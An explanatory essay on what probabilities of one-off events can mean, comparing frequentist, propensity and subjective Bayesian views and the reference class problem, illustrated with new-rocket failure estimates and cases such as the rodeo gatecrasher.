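# Frequentist and subjective Bayesian probability for one-off events, and the role of background knowledge

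## What is a one-off event, and what could its probability mean?

A one-off event is an event considered as a single case, such as one particular election, one war between two named states, or one launch. People often assign probabilities to such events. The mathematics is largely uncontroversial, but philosophers and statisticians have disagreed since the nineteenth century about what the probabilities measure. On a frequency theory, a probability is the proportion of cases in a class that turn out a certain way, or the limit of that proportion in a long series. On a subjective Bayesian theory, it is a person's degree of belief, or credence, given what that person knows. The two theories are much harder to reconcile for something that happens once than for coins and dice.

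How probable is it that a newly designed rocket fails on its first flight? Neutron, a partially reusable rocket from the launch company Rocket Lab, has never flown, so it has no flight record to consult. In October 2026, a manufacturing problem pushed its debut into the following year (Wall, 2026, *Rocket Lab pushes 1st launch of next-gen Neutron rocket to 2027*). Somebody usually has to estimate a new rocket's failure probability despite the missing record. Under US launch rules, published online in the eCFR, a flight safety analysis must include a failure probability even for a vehicle with fewer than two flights, and the estimate must account for the outcomes of earlier vehicles that flew "in similar circumstances".

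The question also needs a definition of "fails". Under the same rules, a flight begins at liftoff and fails if the rocket does not complete some phase of normal flight, so an explosion on the pad before liftoff does not count as a flight failure. *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* (Cross and Vesely, 2018), a NASA study, uses a simpler test, loss of the mission. It covers first and second flights of new or heavily modified launchers whose developers already had at least five successful launches. Of 151 such flights, 15 failed. That is a failure rate of about one in ten for those flights, but it is much harder to say whether one in ten is also the probability that one particular new rocket fails.

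### What "never observed" can mean

Nobody has seen Neutron fail in flight. But people say "it has never happened" in at least three situations, each with a different kind of evidence.

Sometimes an event has never happened even though the trial has taken place many times. United Launch Alliance, an American launch company, had its first outright failure in November 2026, when it lost a Vulcan rocket with 40 satellites aboard, according to CBS News' *United Launch Alliance loses Vulcan rocket and 40 Amazon Leo internet satellites* (2026). The number of earlier flights without a failure is evidence about the probability of failure, though eight clean flights rule out little compared with eight hundred. Vulcan was a new rocket, so the length of the clean run depends on whether we count all the company's flights or only Vulcan's.

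A launch vehicle's first flight is a new combination of mostly familiar parts. Engines of a similar type have burned before, stages have separated, and fairings (the shells that protect the payload) have opened. *Probability of Failure Analysis*, draft guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, covers the case where an operator combines stages and a guidance system from its earlier vehicles for the first time. It counts this as a change big enough to make the old flight history inapplicable or reduce its weight. The parts still have individual records, and Cross and Vesely used such records to build an estimate for a hypothetical new launcher. But the records alone don't establish how well each part's past performance carries over to the new combination.

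Other events are of a new kind, with no series of past trials and no familiar parts from which to build an estimate. An example is a catastrophe caused by a technology that nobody has yet invented. Rocketry has a smaller version of the same problem. Cross and Vesely caution that new launchers, particularly those with new technologies, may fail in ways that nobody has experienced before, and a tally of past engine and separation failures doesn't include those. A single launch can therefore be a new arrangement of familiar parts with respect to the known ways of failing and an event of a new kind with respect to the unknown ones.

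An event can be one-off even if similar events came before it. For example, the ninth flight of a rocket that has flown successfully eight times is a one-off event when someone asks about that particular flight, with its engines and that morning's weather.

### The rules every probability has to obey

The Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov published the standard axioms of probability in 1933. In the elementary form given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002), there are three of them:

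1. No probability is less than 0.
2. Whatever is certain to happen has probability 1.
3. If two events cannot both happen, the probability that one or the other happens is the sum of their separate probabilities.

A first flight either succeeds or fails, so anyone who gives failure a probability of 0.1 must give success 0.9. The probability axioms require the two to sum to 1, but they do not determine the 0.1. The only starting values they set are 1 for what is certain and 0 for what is impossible.

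Probabilities also change with information, and conditional probability expresses this. The probability of A given B, written P(A | B), is the probability that both happen divided by the probability of B, if P(B) is above 0. For a fair die, the probability of a one given an odd number is 1/6 divided by 1/2, which is 1/3. B can be a single finding or everything a reasoner already takes as known, which is that reasoner's background knowledge, K. Queen Mary University of London's *Bayesian approach to probability* introduces this notation with the question of whether a newly developed flight control system contains a critical fault, where there are no earlier instances to count. A person's belief in a statement *a* is then P(a | K). People often shorten this to P(a), which is safe only while K stays the same.

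Bayes' theorem follows from the definition in a couple of lines. Let H be a hypothesis and E a new piece of evidence. The probability that H and E are both true equals P(E | H) × P(H), so:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(not-H | E) = P(E | not-H) × P(not-H) / P(E)

Divide the first line by the second and P(E) cancels:

P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)]

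The ratio of a hypothesis's probability to that of its denial is the odds of the hypothesis, so a probability of 1/10 is odds of 1 to 9. The left-hand side is the posterior odds, the odds after learning E. The first bracket is the prior odds, the odds before learning E. The second bracket is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable E is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. The posterior odds therefore equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio.

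In an invented example, an engineer thinks there is a 1 in 10 probability that a fuel valve is defective. A bench test gives an abnormal reading for 60% of defective valves and 10% of sound ones, and it gives an abnormal reading for this valve. The prior odds are 1 to 9 and the likelihood ratio is 0.6/0.1 = 6, so the posterior odds are 6 to 9. The engineer's probability that the valve is defective therefore rises from 10% to 6/15, or 40%, which means the valve is still more likely to be sound than defective.

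### What the number could describe

If the valve comes from a batch of a hundred, every probability in the calculation is a proportion of valves. Ten valves in the batch are defective, and six of those give abnormal readings. The other ninety are sound, and nine of those give abnormal readings. So six of the fifteen abnormal readings come from defective valves. If the company made only one such valve, to a new design for this rocket, the arithmetic would be the same, but the 1 in 10 would no longer be a proportion of anything in the workshop.

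The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three main things that people may mean by "probability". The first is a physical feature of the world that exists whatever anyone thinks, such as the probability that a radium atom decays within a certain time. The second is a person's degree of confidence, as when someone is unsure whether it will rain in Canberra this week but leans towards thinking it will. The third is the support that a body of evidence gives to a claim, as when geological data make a major Californian earthquake this decade probable, whether or not anyone has drawn that conclusion.

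These probabilities can differ for the same launch. If the new rocket has an undetected crack in a fuel line, it may be physically very likely to fail. The chief engineer, who doesn't know about the crack, might put the probability of failure at 5%, while a more careful reading of the test records might support 20%. These probabilities don't contradict each other, because the first describes the rocket's physical condition, the second the engineer's belief, and the third the support the records provide.

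Arbital's online explainer *Interpretations of "probability"* gives the simpler example of a coin that someone has tossed and covered with a hand. Most people would still say that heads has a probability of 50%, even though the coin has already landed. A frequency theorist takes the 50% to describe a class of similar tosses, about half of which come up heads. For a subjectivist, it describes the ignorance of the person who hasn't looked and the odds at which that person would bet.

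The rival theories mostly take one of the three meanings as central. Frequency and propensity theories are both accounts of physical probability. In the propensity theory, a probability is the tendency of a set-up to produce a result, even on a single trial. Subjective Bayesianism starts from degrees of belief and requires little more than that they follow the probability rules and are updated on evidence. Objective Bayesianism ties belief to support, so the evidence largely or wholly determines which degree of belief is rational. Some philosophers hold that one of these notions is basic and the rest reduce to it. Humphreys (1998), in *Probability, interpretations of*, thinks the search for a single meaning is unprofitable. He counts five distinct concepts and would treat each as a separate subject.

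Jacob Bernoulli gave probability its first systematic treatment in 1713, but the distinction between chance in the world and uncertainty in a mind first appeared in print only around 1840, as Hennig (2020) points out in *Probability Models in Statistical Data Analysis*. Pierre-Simon Laplace's definition of 1814 mixes the two. He defined a probability as the number of favourable cases divided by the number of all cases, but the cases had to be ones "whose existence we are equally uncertain of", so the count of outcomes depended on a state of mind. In 1866 John Venn tied probability to frequencies in a long series, a view that Richard von Mises later made more exact. John Maynard Keynes argued in 1921 that probability is a logical relation between evidence and conclusion. Frank Ramsey replied in 1926 that he could not discern any such relations, and developed an account of probability as personal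 belief; Bruno de Finetti published his own in 1937.

### Two senses of "frequentist"

The word "frequentist" names both a theory of what probability is and a school of statistical method. Members of the school use tools such as significance tests and confidence intervals, and judge them by how often they would mislead people who used them repeatedly. "Bayesian" is similarly ambiguous. According to a text from Clark University, Bayesian statistics is distinctive as a method because it assigns probabilities to hypotheses as well as to data. That leaves some room for disagreement about what those probabilities are. Hennig complains that much of the literature confuses the theory of probability with the choice of method, even though Bayesian calculation also works with frequencies, as in the batch of valves, and there are non-Bayesian ways to reason with degrees of belief.

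A person can use frequentist methods without accepting the frequentist theory of probability. Sprenger's *Statistical Inference Without Frequentist Justifications* (2008) rejects the usual long-run defence of statistical inference but keeps the inference by interpreting its probabilities differently. Arbital favours the subjective interpretation but still urges readers to use frequentist tools wherever those work best. According to Hennig, a statistician may be a frequentist about a randomised drug trial and use degrees of belief for the probability that an accused person is the murderer.

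A rocket operator can submit a failure probability for a single launch to the FAA without taking a position on what a probability is. The FAA's *Guide to Probability of Failure Analysis for New Expendable Launch Vehicles* (2005) gives a failure probability of 0.09 for the ninth flight of a rocket that has flown eight times without failing. This is halfway between zero and the agency's upper confidence limit of 0.18. A rocket that failed 18% of the time would still complete eight flights without a failure about one time in five. The agency also accepts a Bayesian estimate, which starts with one imaginary failure in two imaginary flights and adds the real record, giving one failure in ten flights, or 0.10.

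Hennig thinks this freedom has a limit, because the results of a single analysis have no clear meaning if it is unclear which interpretation the analysis relies on. For example, in a note on the 60% confidence limits in the same guide, the FAA states that there is a 40% chance that the actual probability of failure lies outside them. Under a strict frequency theory this is a mistake, because the rocket's actual failure probability is fixed and either lies inside the limits or does not. The 60% describes the procedure, which would capture the true value at least that often over many uses. A 40% chance that these particular limits miss the true value is a probability for a single case, which only makes sense as a degree of belief or as a measure of what the evidence supports.

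## Can a frequency theory give a one-off event a probability?

The two main frequency theories are finite frequentism, which defines an outcome's probability as its proportion among the actual members of a class, and hypothetical frequentism, which uses the limit that this proportion would approach if the class went on without end. Both have trouble with an event that happens only once, and some frequentists think we should give such an event no probability at all.

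### Actual proportions

John Venn stated the finite version in 1876, when he wrote of the proportion of male to female births that "probability is nothing but that proportion" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Cross and Vesely counted 15 failures in 151 early flights of new launchers. On this view, 15/151 is the probability of failure in that class, rather than just evidence about it.

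The theory's great attraction is that anyone with the records can work out such a probability. But small classes cause problems. A coin tossed only once has a frequency of heads of either 0 or 1, however it is weighted. A coin that is never tossed has no frequency of heads, so the theory gives it no probability of heads, even though it would still have a diameter if nobody measured it. If the class is Neutron's own flights, then Neutron has no probability of failure today, and after its first flight the probability will be 0 or 1.

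A few more trials don't solve the problem. Two tosses can only give a frequency of 0, 1/2 or 1, and an odd number of tosses can't give 1/2, so every coin would count as biased. A class of 151 flights can only give multiples of 1/151. A thousand tosses can also count as one trial of a bigger experiment, and then the sequence that came up has a frequency of 1.

Finite frequentism also produces probabilities where there don't seem to be any. The encyclopedia's example is a class made up of a philosopher, the Eiffel Tower, a sandcastle in Santa Monica and Mount Everest. Two of the four are under seven feet tall, but it would be odd to conclude that the philosopher's probability of being under seven feet tall is 1/2.

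Alan Hájek (1996), in *"Mises redux" — Redux*, collected fifteen arguments against the finite version of the frequency theory. He called it "good methodology, bad analysis". Counting is a good way to estimate a probability, but a fair coin can land heads on nine of ten tosses. That would be impossible if its probability of heads were just the proportion of tosses that landed heads.

### Endless series

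Richard von Mises avoided these problems by defining probability for infinite sequences. One of his examples starts with a large group of healthy 40-year-old men. An observer writes down a one for each man who reaches his 41st birthday and a zero for each man who dies first. Von Mises called the idealised, endless version of such a list a collective, and he required it to satisfy two axioms:

- **Convergence:** the proportion of each result approaches a fixed limit as the sequence goes on.
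- **Randomness:** the limit stays the same in any endless subsequence that a person could pick out without looking at the results being picked. The rule for picking may use an item's position and the results before it.

The second axiom excludes sequences like heads, tails, heads, tails, repeated forever. Half the results are heads, but the odd-numbered tosses are all heads, so a gambler who noticed the pattern would win every bet. In real games of chance, betting systems that rely on such patterns don't work. Von Mises gave that experience as his reason for the axiom in his 1940 address, *On the Foundations of Probability and Statistics*. He also needed an axiom of this kind to derive the ordinary rule that if a one has probability *p*, two ones in a row have probability *p*².

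No real sequence is infinite. Von Mises replied that no real straight line is infinite either, and geometry still relies on infinite lines.

In von Mises's frequency theory, a result has a probability only as a member of a collective. The same man may belong to several collectives with different limiting frequencies of death, so he can have several probabilities of dying this year, none of which belongs to him as an individual. Von Mises concluded that the phrase "probability of death", applied to one person, "has no meaning at all for us", even if we know that person's health in detail. He also refused to apply the theory to the question of whether Napoleon was a historical figure or a solar myth.

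The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that this reasoning goes further than von Mises admitted. A million people are also a finite group, so the phrase should have no meaning for them either. The comparison with geometry helps here, because a million people, unlike one person, can resemble an endless sequence in having a stable proportion of deaths.

The randomness axiom also had a problem. In 1939 Jean Ville proved that, for any countable list of permitted rules, there is a collective for a fair coin in which the frequency of heads eventually approaches one-half only from above. A gambler who always bet on heads would be sure to come out ahead at some point, although the axiom was meant to exclude successful gambling. Hans Reichenbach, in *Philosophical Foundations of Probability*, required only that the frequency have a limit, so his theory includes even the alternating sequence.

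### Hájek's case against the endless series

In 2009 Hájek published fifteen more arguments, these against hypothetical frequentism. One is that the limit of a proportion in an endless series depends on the order. Half of the positive whole numbers are even if we list them in the usual way. But we can also list them with three odd numbers before each even one: 1, 3, 5, 2, 7, 9, 11, 4, and so on. Every number still appears exactly once, but the proportion of even numbers now approaches a quarter. In the same way, rearranging an endless series of tosses can give heads any limit from 0 to 1, whereas the proportion of heads in a finite series doesn't depend on the order.

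The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a coin tossed repeatedly on a train that shunts back and forth along an east–west track. The tosses have one order in time and another from west to east, and the two orders could give different limiting frequencies. Hubert (2020), in *Reviving Frequentism*, defends using the order in time as the physically privileged one, and notes that observers in relative motion would still agree on it for a single series of tosses. This seems a reasonable answer for coins.

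A second argument is a stronger objection in the case of one-off events. Suppose a coin is tossed only once and lands heads. Hájek thinks there is no fact about how it would have landed on a second toss, and that anyone who insists on a definite answer has misunderstood chance. If he is right, it is hard to see how there could be a fact about how an infinite series of tosses would have landed.

The series that a coin might have produced don't all have the same limit, so a frequentist can't argue that the individual results don't matter because the limit would be the same anyway. A fair coin could land heads forever. It could also produce one head and one tail, then two heads and two tails, then four heads and four tails, doubling every time, so that the proportion of heads keeps swinging between one-half and about two-thirds. A frequentist who dismisses these series as wildly improbable is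 using probability to explain what probability is.

An ordinary coin can be tossed many times, so there are actual results to extrapolate from. John Kerrich recorded 10,000 tosses, of which 5,067 were heads. A rocket that flies once supplies only one result. The rest of the series is imaginary, and someone has to decide what stays the same from one imaginary flight to the next.

### Refusing the question

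Von Mises accepted that single events have no probability. He compared "the probability of winning a battle" with the "work" an actor does in reciting a part. The physicist's definition of work excludes the actor's efforts, and nobody thinks this is a fault in physics.

This position is consistent, and an appeal to everyday speech doesn't refute it. But a frequency theorist who holds it can't offer a probability for the case at hand to a launch operator deciding whether to fly or a patient deciding whether to have an operation. *Should Bayesians Bet Where Frequentists Fear to Tread?* (2022) goes further, arguing that the frequency theory on its own is irrelevant to the single case and that Bayesians can't make it relevant either. The second claim is much more contentious. Many Bayesians accept a rule that someone who knows the frequency, and nothing else that bears on the case, should adopt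 it as their degree of belief. But they have to add this rule to the frequency theory, because it is a rule about belief.

### Betting on the class

Reichenbach wanted to allow talk of single cases while keeping a frequency theory. *Probability and Induction*, a chapter of his 1938 book *Experience and Prediction*, considers a person who expects, with probability 5/6, that a die will show more than one. One throw can't verify the 5/6, because a one was always possible and a four could also have come up if the probability had been 3/4 or even 1/6. Reichenbach held that a statement has meaning only if observation can test it, so he concluded that the 5/6 must be about a class of throws.

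Reichenbach applied this to cases where the class is much less obvious. One example was historians' claim that Napoleon was highly probably ill during the battle of Leipzig. Reichenbach took the class to be reports from similar chronicles, and the probability to be the proportion of them that later checks confirm. When a doctor says that a patient with tuberculosis will probably die, he took the class to be similar patients. He also raised the natural objection that if the patient is our friend, we want to know about our friend, and statistics about other people seem irrelevant.

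He answered that we treat the prediction as a wager, which he called a posit. A posit is a statement we act on as if it were true, without knowing that it is, because doing so brings the most successes over many cases. With the die, a person who always bets on "more than one" wins 5/6 of the time, or about 83%. Someone who bets on "one" in a random sixth of the throws, to match the frequencies, wins only 26 times in 36, or about 72%.

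The wagers needn't all be of the same kind. An insurer can treat one satellite launch as part of a long series of wagers that includes ships and warehouses, and most people make enough uncertain decisions in a lifetime for a good average to matter to them. This answer is weakest when a decision is so large that the person could never make up the loss. A good average is also a reason to follow a general policy, which doesn't answer the family's question about the friend.

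Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2008) accept the criticism that the posits used to defend the frequency theory lead to predictions nobody can falsify. They find more value in a second kind of posit that Reichenbach used, which they show is equivalent, in particular circumstances, to a form of Bayesian updating for uncertain evidence.

### Trusting the procedure

Jerzy Neyman, the statistician who developed confidence intervals in the 1930s, assigned the probability to the procedure that produces an interval. As with the FAA's 60% limits, the 95% in a 95% confidence interval is that procedure's long-run success rate, not the probability that one particular interval contains the true value.

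That guarantee holds even if each use of the method is on a different problem, but it can be a poor guide to a particular interval. Suppose a gauge reads up to 0.5 mm too high or too low, with all errors in that range equally likely. An inspector measures a bolt twice and reports the interval between the two readings. The readings fall on opposite sides of the true length half the time, so this is a 50% confidence interval. Two readings on the same side can't be more than 0.5 mm apart, so if the readings are 0.7 mm apart, the interval certainly contains the true length. If they are only 0.1 mm apart, intervals like this one contain it just one time in nine. The procedure still has a 50% success rate overall, but a sensible inspector would not apply that figure to either interval.

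Many frequentists would fix this by counting only pairs of readings with the same gap. But that requires choosing a more suitable class, and the original guarantee didn't specify which class the inspector should choose.

The FAA's confidence limits are limits on a rocket's failure probability, which for a frequentist must itself be a frequency in some long series of flights. If the rocket flies only once, the interval estimates a frequency in an imaginary series, and Hájek's doubts about such series apply again. Neyman's approach measures how reliable a method of estimation is, but it doesn't give the single launch a frequency.

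### Two recent defences

Steeger (2022), in *Hypothetical frequencies as approximations*, thinks Hájek's arguments give good reason to stop imagining infinite series, but not to stop using limits. As a sphere grows, the ratio of its surface area to its volume, 3/*r*, approaches zero. Zero is therefore a good approximation of the ratio for very large spheres, even if no infinite sphere exists. Steeger treats probability in the same way. A class has probability *p* for some attribute if *p* is the limit in a mathematical sequence chosen to represent the class and is close enough to the actual proportion of members with that attribute.

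"Close enough" means within a stated margin of error. For ordinary coin tosses and a margin of 0.05, one-half works well. Persi Diaconis and colleagues found that a tossed coin lands on the side it started on about 51% of the time, so we would need a different model for a much smaller margin and about a quarter of a million tosses. The reordering argument no longer applies, because the finite proportion doesn't depend on order and the infinite sequence is only a tool for describing it. For the same reason, it no longer matters how an imaginary tenth toss would have landed.

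The single case remains awkward. If a coin lands heads on its only toss, the actual frequency is 1, so a probability of one-half counts as close to it only if the margin is at least 0.5. That margin would also allow 0.6, 0.8 and 0.95. Steeger sees the problem and falls back on a more modest hypothetical, that if someone had tossed the coin a large but finite number of times, about half the results would have been heads. This is plausible for a coin, because we know about its symmetry and have seen many others like it. It is much less clear what to imagine for the maiden flight of a new rocket, because a repeat would not be a maiden flight, and engineers make changes after a failure.

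Hubert grounds the hypothetical in a deterministic physical theory, such as Newton's mechanics, in which the initial state of the universe settles how every toss lands. Some initial states would lead to a world where fair coins nearly always land heads, but in almost all initial states, by a suitable measure of size, the long-run proportion of heads is close to one-half. Hubert calls such behaviour typical. For a million tosses, the inequality he uses implies that the proportion of heads is within one percentage point of one-half in at least 99% of the possible initial states, by that measure. In his account, a probability is a long-run frequency that is typical in this sense.

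This gives Hubert a direct answer to Hájek. There is a fact about how the coin would have landed on the second toss, because the laws and initial conditions determine it. The answer requires the underlying physics to be deterministic, or the account to be extended to indeterministic theories, which Hubert leaves for future work. It also relies on a measure that makes some sets of initial states large and others negligible. Critics may suspect that this measure is itself a probability, although Hubert argues that "almost all" is a cruder and more basic idea than probability.

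Hubert defends frequentism in recent work, but his definition of probability applies only to processes that are repeatable in principle. He agrees with von Mises that frequencies cannot supply probabilities for single cases, and suggests that we understand those probabilities as degrees of belief, as subjective Bayesians do.

### Propensities

Karl Popper tried to give single events a physical probability of their own. He was thinking of quantum mechanics, where physicists give a particular radium atom a probability of 1/2 of decaying within 1,600 years. In 1957 he proposed that such a probability is a propensity, a tendency that belongs to a whole experimental set-up. A glass can be fragile even if nobody ever drops it, and a coin-tossing set-up could likewise have a tendency to produce heads even if it is never used.

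Popper first described propensity as a tendency to produce a certain frequency in an endless series of repetitions, which has many of the same problems as von Mises's theory. Later he and others attached propensities directly to single occasions. This gives a one-off event a probability, but one that is very hard to test because, as with Reichenbach's die, a single result is compatible with almost any propensity. Donald Gillies, who prefers a long-run version of the theory, calls single-case propensities "metaphysical rather than scientific". Saying that a rocket has a 10% propensity to fail also explains little unless we can say what kind of physical property this is and how to measure it.

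In his later work, Popper made propensities depend on the whole physical situation. For a rocket, this includes every hidden crack and loose connector. If the physics is deterministic at that scale, the propensity to fail is already 0 or 1. If it isn't, the propensity may be somewhere in between, but nobody has the information to calculate it.

Propensity theories also face a formal problem, which Paul Humphreys raised in 1985. The probability rules let us reverse a conditional probability, but we can't reverse cause and effect. In the earlier fuel valve example, a defective valve gave an abnormal reading 60% of the time, and Bayes' theorem turned this into a 40% probability that a valve with an abnormal reading was defective. The 60% could be a propensity, because the defect tends to cause the reading, but the 40% can't be, because the reading has no tendency to make the valve defective.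 Some propensity theorists have responded by changing the probability rules. A frequentist can interpret both numbers as frequencies in a batch of valves.

### Answerable to counts

A frequency theorist can at least say what evidence would count against a probability. Suppose one analyst had given each of Cross and Vesely's 151 flights a 1 in 100 probability of failure, and another had said 1 in 10. The first would have expected one or two failures and the second about 15, and there were 15. If the flights were independent, the first analyst's figure would make a count that high less likely than one in a billion. No single launch could have distinguished the two estimates so clearly, and the analysts could have seen which was better without a theory of what probability is. But the comparison depends on someone having already decided which flights to count.

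## Which past cases should a one-off event be compared with?

John Venn used an imaginary man of 50 called John Smith to explain why it is hard to decide which cases to count. If eight in ten men of that age live to 61, Smith's probability of doing so could be estimated as 0.8. Smith is also English and has tuberculosis, and counting only men with tuberculosis would give a lower estimate because they tend to die younger than other men. He belongs to as many classes as he has characteristics, and none of those characteristics determines which class to use.

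Venn then asked whether Smith, who is English and consumptive, should go to live in Madeira. Suppose living there harms nine out of ten English people but benefits nine out of ten consumptives. Both statistics can be true and both apply to Smith, but the first is a reason to stay at home and the second is a reason to go. We can't work out from them how consumptive English people fare on the island, since nearly all of them might die there or nearly all might recover.

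Choosing which past cases to compare an event with is known as the reference class problem. A reference class is a group of similar cases whose frequency we use to estimate the event's probability. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) defines the problem as arising when an event belongs to two or more classes, the outcome has a different frequency in each, and no class lies wholly inside another. The event then has several candidate probabilities, and no class is plainly the right one.

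### Did Alfred pay?

Roth and Tolbert use a later variant of a well-known legal example that the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen introduced in 1977. Of 1,000 people at a rodeo, only 10 paid to get in. Alfred was there, so the probability that he didn't pay is 0.99 if we judge him as an attendee. But he is also a former boy scout, and only about one in ten of the former scouts at the rodeo didn't pay. He is Canadian too, and about a third of the Canadians there didn't pay. If we judge him as a former scout or as a Canadian, he probably did pay. There are no data on other Canadian former scouts, because Alfred is the only one.

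The variant comes from Bolinger, in *The rational impermissibility of accepting (some) racial generalizations*, who points out that a civil court needs only the balance of probabilities to find someone liable. The figure for attendees easily meets that standard, but it still seems wrong to fine Alfred on that basis. Bolinger argues that this is because the court would run an unacceptable risk of wronging him. The figures for scouts and Canadians are a further reason for doubt, since they suggest that he is not liable.

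Some people would say that none of these classes tells us anything about Alfred. In 1942 the psychologist Gordon Allport argued this about young offenders. Even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, he wrote, it doesn't follow that this delinquent has an 80% chance of reoffending, because he is certain either to reoffend or to go straight. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (2025) accepts that every case is unique but finds it too strong to conclude that class membership never supports an inference. Also, only someone who knew all the causes at work could be certain which the delinquent will do, and a parole board has to decide even when it knows little beyond his home life.

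### The narrowest class with good data

Hans Reichenbach proposed using the narrowest class for which we have reliable statistics. Former scouts at the rodeo are a narrower class than people at the rodeo, so under his rule we discard the 0.99.

The rule also explains what went wrong in a real case that Bolinger and Roth and Tolbert both discuss. The historian John Hope Franklin, who was black, was a member of the Cosmos Club in Washington. One evening a woman there presented him with her coat check and ordered him to bring her coat. Nearly all the black men in the club were attendants, so a person who knew only Franklin's race might have thought him likely to be one. But all the attendants wore uniforms, and Franklin was not wearing one. Among black men at the club without a uniform, the proportion of attendants was zero. (Bolinger thinks the assumption was also irrational for another reason,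 the wrong it risked doing to him.)

Narrower classes are more relevant but usually contain fewer cases. If the true failure rate of new rockets is 10%, the proportion of failures in a class of 151 flights will typically differ from it by about 2.4 percentage points. In a class of 15 flights, it will typically differ by about 8 points, nearly as much as the rate itself. Venn advised widening the class as long as the gain in the number of cases outweighs the loss in relevance. This is sensible, but two careful analysts could stop at different points.

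Taken literally, the preference for narrow classes also leads to absurd results. The narrowest class to which Alfred belongs contains only Alfred, and its frequency of non-payment is either 0 or 1. Thorn's *Two Problems of Direct Inference* discusses whether a neighbour's dachshund, Flint, will live to twelve. The class made up of Flint and every dachshund that died before that age is narrower than the class of all dachshunds, and almost none of its members reach twelve, but this is no reason to expect Flint to die young. To exclude such classes, the rule must also specify which groupings are relevant.

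### Why overlapping classes defeat the rule

Kyburg (2013), in *Objective Probability*, turns Reichenbach's idea into a procedure:

1. List every class to which the event is known to belong and for which we know a frequency.
2. Compare the classes in pairs. If two frequencies differ and one class is known to lie inside the other, cross out the wider class.
3. If the frequencies differ and neither class is known to lie inside the other, cross out both.

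Any classes left on the list have the same frequency, which is the event's probability. In Alfred's case, the class of former scouts eliminates the class of attendees, and then the classes of former scouts and Canadians eliminate each other, leaving none. Kyburg acknowledges that this version of the rule gives no probability in such cases.

The members that two classes share may not resemble either class as a whole. Suppose that ten people in the crowd paid, including eight of the nine former scouts and two of the three Canadians, and that Alfred is the only person in both groups. These figures are consistent with Alfred having paid or not. If he didn't pay, the eight scouts and two Canadians who did are ten different people. If he did, then he, seven other scouts and one other Canadian make nine, and the tenth is someone in neither group.

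Reichenbach advised making no judgment in such cases until we know more about the overlap between the classes. That works for Venn's consumptive English people, whom a doctor could count. For Alfred there is nobody else to count, and the same is true of any one-off event whose combination of features is new. Neutron, for example, is both a Rocket Lab vehicle and a new rocket on its first flight, and hardly any past cases fit both descriptions.

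Kyburg's remedy is to allow ranges. In a later version, which he developed with Choh Man Teng, the probability lies in the smallest range that covers the conflicting frequencies. For Alfred, that puts the probability of not having paid between 0.1 and 0.33. Thorn, in *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem*, argues that we can often do better. If the frequencies in the two classes are *r*₁ and *r*₂, his formula gives the probability as:

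*r*₁*r*₂ / [*r*₁*r*₂ + (1 − *r*₁)(1 − *r*₂)]

One of Thorn's examples is a man who lives in a south-facing apartment on the third floor. If 60% of people in south-facing apartments own cars, and 40% of people on the third floor do, the formula gives a probability of 0.5 that he owns a car. If the frequencies are 60% and 70%, it gives 0.78, which is outside Kyburg and Teng's range. Thorn reasons that if each of two characteristics makes something likely, having both should make it even more likely. By the same reasoning, the probability that Alfred hasn't paid falls to about 0.05.

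This is plausible for car owners, but the formula treats a frequency of one-half as no evidence either way. At a rodeo where 99% of people failed to pay, a group in which half paid would be unusually honest, and belonging to it ought to count in Alfred's favour. John Pollock proposed a formula that does take the wider population into account. For the rodeo crowd, it gives a probability of less than one in a thousand that Alfred did not pay. Thorn objects that it produces peculiar results whenever the overall rate is very high or very low. The three formal methods therefore give quite different answers from the same statistics, and Thorn accepts that the true frequency in an overlap may be far from the number his formula gives.

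### A problem for other theories too

Hájek argued in 2007 that versions of all the main rivals to frequency theories also have the reference class problem. Laplace's definition relies on a list of equally possible cases, but we can divide a situation into cases in more than one way. A propensity belongs to a kind of set-up, and a single launch is an example of many kinds. For Keynes, the probability of a conclusion depends on the evidence we relate it to, so we have to specify the evidence.

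A subjective Bayesian can avoid choosing a comparison group by allowing any coherent degree of belief, so 0.99, 0.1 and 0.33 are all acceptable for Alfred, and so is 0.6. Hájek calls theories that do this "no-theory" theories, because they leave it unclear why probabilities should guide decisions. A Bayesian who adds the rule that beliefs should match known frequencies has a more useful theory, but must then decide which frequency to match.

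Hájek separates two problems here. The metaphysical problem is that an event seems to have no single true probability, only a different one for each class. He thinks we can dissolve this problem by treating conditional probability, P(A | B), as basic rather than deriving it from unconditional probabilities. Every probability then has a condition, just as every distance is between two places. The probability that Alfred didn't pay is 0.99 given that he attended, and 0.1 given that he attended and is a former scout. These probabilities don't contradict each other because their conditions differ.

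Hájek concedes that the epistemological problem remains of which of these conditional probabilities should guide our beliefs and actions. Using the probability given everything we know doesn't solve it, because we know so much about Alfred that no other case matches him. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, makes a similar point about medicine. The philosopher Jonathan Fuller had proposed that doctors treat a patient's probability as a degree of belief, partly to avoid such difficulties. Devanesan replies that the doctor must still decide which objective considerations should shape that belief. This seems right to many philosophers, though *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) holds that we construct probabilities and denies that the choice of class is a real problem.

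### When there are many predictions

Roth and Tolbert think insurers and hospitals are in a much better position than someone judging Alfred, because they make thousands of predictions. Suppose a hospital has two statistical models that estimate each patient's probability of readmission. Both are accurate on average for every group anyone has checked, but they often disagree about individual patients.

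The hospital can take the patients on whom the models differ substantially and split them by which model gives the higher probability. Suppose the first model is higher for 600 patients, and its predictions for them average 30% while the second model's average 10%. The hospital then checks what share of the 600 came back. If 12% did, the first model was off by 18 points and the second by 2. Whatever the share, at least one model must be off by at least 10 points, because the averages are 20 points apart.

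The hospital can then correct the less accurate model for those patients, which lowers its average squared error, and look for disagreements again. The error can't fall below zero, so the process has to end, and it ends with two models that rarely differ by much. In Roth and Tolbert's example, about 34,000 records are enough to bring the models within five percentage points of each other for 95% of patients. (This leaves out constant factors, so the real requirement could be larger.)

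The patients on whom the models disagree in effect form a new reference class, and the hospital has enough of them to check which model was wrong. The method assumes that the records are a random sample of the kind of patients whose outcomes the hospital wants to predict. Even after the models agree, both can still be wrong about a particular patient. Roth and Tolbert state that the method doesn't help with a lone prediction, such as the probability that Neutron's first flight fails.

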